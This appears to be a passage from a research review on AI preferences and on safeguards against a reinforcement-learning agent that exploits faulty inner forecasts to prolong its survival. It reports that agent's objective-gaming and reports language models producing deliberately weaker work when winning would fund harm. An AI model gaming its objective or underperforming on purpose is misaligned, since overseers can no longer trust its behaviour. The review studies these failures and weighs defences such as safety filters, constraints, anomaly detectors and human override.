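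Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a similar concern about surveys that measure which culture's values a language model shares. They tested whether the result reflects the model or the survey's design, and whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. They conclude that current surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks. Their study concerns cultural values, so it doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues' rankings.

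Combining different tests may help separate a model's preferences from its mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen kinds of choice task because no single one can identify all the preferences it estimates. Its statistical model gives better options a higher probability of being chosen but also allows for occasional random choices, so one inconsistent answer doesn't necessarily mean the preference has changed.

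Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven language models ranked outcomes consistently. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

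Three AI judges compared the paired entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the ranking made no detectable difference. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a strong effort, the resulting entries won 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. This shows that the models could write better entries and that the judges could notice the improvement.

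When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated outcome. This suggests that the models didn't completely ignore the imaginary sponsor, although one could object that they didn't treat it as a real incentive. They may have learned to avoid helping harmful causes without learning to work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

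The experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking need not act as a general motive, but it doesn't show that elicited preferences never matter. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models and measured only the quality of writing. They also describe an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. The results for task performance in that study were mixed or showed no effect.

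## Which safeguards would prevent this kind of exploitation?

Liu and colleagues suggest minimum weights for safety, checks on the inner controller's skills, blocked actions, fallback policies, a broader outer objective and human override, but they tested none of these. These safeguards would mainly limit the harm an odd preference can do, and most would still let the battery agent favour energy when no battery remains. Training the inner controller in the states it neglected would address the probable cause, though the agent might then not survive as long.

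### Minimum weights for safety

A minimum weight, or floor, prevents the preference function from ignoring safety whenever taking a risk would help the agent survive. Liu and colleagues write it as:

safety weight in state s ≥ η(s)

Designers choose the minimum η(s), which can vary with the situation. The results for fixed preferences in the advanced world give a rough idea of the tradeoff. The weights in each preference are for achievement, energy and safety, in that order, and the second preference in each pair moves 0.2 of the weight to safety.

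| Fixed preference | Steps survived | Steps in the zone | Episodes ending in a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 14.24 | 0.77 | 53% |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 12.77 | 0.66 | 68% |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 13.36 | 0.61 | 71% |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 13.32 | 0.44 | 80% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 13.12 | 0.32 | 85% |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 13.08 | 0.32 | 86% |

For an agent whose preferences cover only energy, the change cuts time in the danger zone by 14 percent and survival by 10 percent. The agent also asks for help more often, so much of the reduction in danger may come from shorter episodes. Time in the zone falls only from 5.4 to 5.2 steps per 100 steps survived. The middle pair looks much better, with 28 percent fewer steps in the zone and almost no loss of survival. In the last pair, the extra safety weight makes almost no difference.

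Fixed preferences only roughly predict how a learned function with a floor on its safety weight would behave, because the function changes its weights during the episode and the floor takes effect only in states where it would otherwise give safety less weight. If the function trained with the floor in place, it might also find easier ways to meet it. A very low floor probably achieves little. Both handwritten rules keep the safety weight at 0.05 in the advanced world, yet the battery rule's agent spends more time in the zone than the learned function's agent, which has no floor.

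A safety floor may also fail to stop the odd energy preference. With a floor of 0.2, the function can still choose (0, 0.8, 0.2) when the box is empty. The floor would help when the agent has one point of energy left, because running out lowers safety by 10 points in this world. Asking for help would then score 2 points higher, which should break the near-ties there. With more energy left and no danger nearby, a faulty energy forecast could still keep the agent moving.

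Designers could instead cap the energy weight whenever the box is empty. That would remove the odd weights by definition, but the function could output another preference that produces the same action, and an auditor would lose a useful warning sign.

### Limits on outcomes

The same safety weight can produce different levels of safety. Four of the fixed preferences in the advanced world have a safety weight of 0.4, but time in the zone ranges from 0.28 to 0.52 steps per episode, depending on how the remaining weight is divided. Designers who want at most 0.3 steps per episode would do better to require that limit directly.

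Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about treating safety as one more weighted objective, which in general doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give a small example in which no fixed weight works. Suppose we want to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimise:

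cos x + c sin x

If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. When c is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, so no value of c puts the minimum at π/6.

One alternative is to let the penalty adjust during training:

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + step size × (measured amount − limit))

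The penalty grows while the system exceeds the limit and shrinks while the system is below it. Adjusting the penalty this way can also reduce the number of training runs needed. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, designers who wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters needed seven training runs to find a suitable fixed penalty, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

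Reinforcement learning experiments support the distinction. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of visual safety tasks, a fixed penalty traded off reward against safety but didn't guarantee that the agent would stay under the safety limit. A method with an adjustable penalty stayed close to the limit but fluctuated around it, and often earned the lowest rewards. Tighter limits reduced its rewards further. Tomilin and colleagues note that an agent can still improve within a limit by refining its strategy.

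Limits during training are harder to guarantee, because the agent has to explore before it has learned what is dangerous. Li and colleagues prove that their method can, with high probability, keep every policy it runs during learning within the limits. The method requires knowing in advance a policy that stays strictly within the limits, and how much danger that policy involves. For driving, they suggest a cautious rule-based controller. The battery agent could start from a policy of asking for help immediately, which is safe but of little use. A limit on danger would still not ensure that an agent with a high energy weight seeks energy.

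### Checking skills and blocking actions

The preference function can reuse any behaviour in the repertoire, including a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues therefore propose checking all the inner policies before the second stage and excluding prohibited behaviour.

A complete check takes a lot of computation. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that fully assuring a reinforcement learning agent would mean exploring every combination of state and action. In the advanced world, weights in steps of 0.01 give 5,151 preferences. Checking each in all 260 million states would take about 1.3 trillion calculations, so designers would have to sample. Tests with constant preferences need less computation, but they would mostly miss the states that the agent reaches by switching preferences.

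It is also unclear what the check should prohibit. Moving around with little energy and an empty box isn't dangerous, but energy priority shouldn't produce it. Designers can't delete just the bad skill, because one network produces all the behaviours. They would have to retrain the network or forbid some of the preferences.

Blocking actions is simpler, because a filter can stop a dangerous move whatever the weights are. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. The ideal filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent to a state where it could no longer be sure of staying safe. An agent that learns to act optimally with this filter and keeps using it after training does as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

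They tested approximate filters on two tasks with a simulated car, using five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre and allowed no violations during training. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Final performance with either filter matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

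The proof compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* agent, so a strict safety rule can still reduce survival. In the advanced world, the battery box and the centre of the danger zone can occupy 240 pairs of cells, and the two are neighbours in 84 of them. A filter that blocked the whole zone would put the batteries out of reach in at least 35 percent of episodes. The agent starts inside the zone equally often, whereas the proof assumes a safe start. Blocking only the centre cell would not reduce survival, since entering it always ends the episode. Neither filter would affect odd energy weights that only keep the agent moving outside the zone.

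When the dangerous actions aren't known in advance, the filter has to predict them. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this with simulated diabetes patients, using eight constrained methods to train policies that recommend insulin and meals. They trained each policy on a single patient and tested it on others. With seven of the methods, the share of time patients spent in the healthy glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Meeting a safety limit in training therefore didn't guarantee safety for new patients.

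Adding a filter that predicted each patient's glucose levels and discouraged actions likely to take them out of range recovered up to 14 points. However, in patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, glucose levels became more variable under three of the methods. A simpler filter with fixed rules often worsened results, because large insulin corrections led to low glucose, which prompted extra meals and then another rise. The fixed rules could still outperform the predictive filter when the underlying policy was very poor.

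A predictive filter can have the same weakness as the battery agent's inner controller. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) warns of false confidence when a filter's training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Fallback policies in unfamiliar states

In an unfamiliar state, the preference function may return weights that make no sense. Liu and colleagues propose detecting such states and handing control to a fallback policy. For the battery agent, the detector would have to use the inner controller's training records and check each state together with its preference. The preference function has often encountered an empty box, but the inner controller may have had little training in that state with energy as the priority. A detector trained on the finished agent's ordinary episodes would therefore treat such states as normal.

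Even good detectors raise many false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, mostly on sensor faults. The best one learned how states normally follow from actions and looked for departures from that pattern. It gave a faulty step a higher anomaly score than a normal one about 96 percent of the time. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8 percent of normal ones.

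If 1 percent of steps were unfamiliar, those rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 127 false ones in 1,000 steps, so only 7 percent of the alarms would be correct. Evaluations can also overstate a detector's accuracy. Eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to find faults in clean runs when the researchers compared later steps with earlier ones, because the scores drifted during an episode.

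The best detector would probably do worse on the battery puzzle. The rules of the world don't change when the box is empty, so each move has the expected result. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that models of transitions can't detect an agent in unfamiliar territory if its individual moves remain predictable. Their detector also averages its scores over 20 steps, and the battery agent lasts only about 15.

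The choice of fallback matters too. Asking for help avoids danger but ends the episode. The battery rule is easy to understand, but it acts through the same inner controller, so the same faulty forecasts can affect it. The direct survival controller avoids this problem, and in the advanced world it lived longer and spent less time in the danger zone than the learned function's agent. A designer who trusted it as a fallback would need a reason, such as wanting fruit, not to use it all the time.

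### Repairing the inner controller

If poor coverage causes the odd weights, more training in the neglected states should remove the reason for them. With accurate forecasts, giving energy full priority would make the agent ask for help immediately when the box is empty, so a retrained preference function should stop giving energy full priority in that state.

Starting training episodes from a wider range of states would improve coverage. The basic world has 648 arrangements of the agent, tree and box. With five possible fruit counts and five energy levels, this gives 16,200 states with an empty box. Starting once from each state under each of eleven preferences would take 178,200 episodes of at most five steps. The network would need more training than that, but the amount of computation is modest for a world this small. The advanced world would require sampling the starting states.

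Accurate forecasts could also shorten the agent's life, because a faulty forecast may be what keeps it going once there is nothing left to collect. Designers could compensate by adding an inner objective that gives 1 point for each step survived. However, the preference function could then put all its weight on that objective, and the agent might neglect fruit almost as much as the direct survival controller does.

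Another option is to train both levels together, which would give the inner controller practice in the states and preferences that the upper level actually uses. Liu and colleagues froze the inner controller because joint training often gets stuck in poor solutions and requires each level to adapt to changes in the other. Joint training could also weaken the meaning of the weights. The energy weight would stay tied to energy rewards if the inner controller kept learning only from achievement, energy and safety, but that tie could disappear if the survival reward also changed the inner controller.

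Either repair could lead to new exploits. A retrained preference function will take the agent to different states, where the controller may have other errors, and survival training will favour any error that lengthens the agent's life. Kieto's experiments with a computer game suggest that one round of retraining may not be enough, since the world model still overpredicted falling towers afterwards, though less than before. The audit would therefore have to be repeated after each round of training. Liu and colleagues tried neither wider starting states nor joint training.

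### A broader outer objective and human override

A broader outer objective addresses a different fault, which is that survival leaves out things people want. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the task, safety and human interests, with explicit limits where necessary. But people must then decide how much each part matters, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Designers could subtract a fixed penalty from the survival score for each step in the danger zone. Based on the published averages, the agent with the learned function would still outscore every fixed preference until the penalty exceeded about 5.7 steps of survival, when a fixed preference of (0.6, 0, 0.4) would overtake it. A function trained on the new score might outscore both, but nobody has tried this.

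The odd energy weights could survive this change, because they would still benefit the agent wherever they kept it alive without leading it into danger. A penalty for running out of energy would encourage the agent to ask for help when it is down to its last energy point, without reducing its survival, but it wouldn't correct faulty forecasts at higher energy levels. Cao and colleagues' penalty for prioritising unattainable objectives targets the puzzle more directly, but it could remove any survival benefit the agent gets from the odd weights.

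Human override could in principle deal with any fault that a supervisor notices in time. Liu and colleagues want supervisors to be able to inspect preferences, replace unsafe ones, disable skills and return control to a tested fallback, but their experiments included no supervisor. The main drawback is the attention required, since a false alarm rate of 12.8 percent would mean about two false alarms in every 15-step episode. The weights could also mislead the supervisor unless the display showed whether any battery remained.

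### The case for a handwritten rule

The battery rule came within half a step of the learned function in both worlds. It needs no second stage of training, anyone can read it, and it gives energy little or no weight when the box is empty.

Liu and colleagues object that a rule requires someone to know which features of the state matter. This is a real difficulty, since their seemingly sensible rule of switching priorities when energy runs low worked less well in the basic world than a constant even split. Writing a good rule would be even harder with dozens of objectives or a state that people can't easily describe. A rule also doesn't fix the inner controller, whose forecasts may be wrong even when the weights are sensible.

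For these two worlds, however, the rule seems the better choice unless an extra 0.4 steps justifies using a network that needs a detailed audit. The rule's main weakness is that its agent spends more time in the danger zone. Giving safety more weight once the batteries are gone might reduce that time.

Designers could also let a computer choose the rule's weights. The 21 fixed preferences already tested in the advanced world give 441 possible rules, each with one preference for when a battery remains and one for when none does. A search for the longest survival might still favor energy when no battery remains, but designers could see that choice in the rule.
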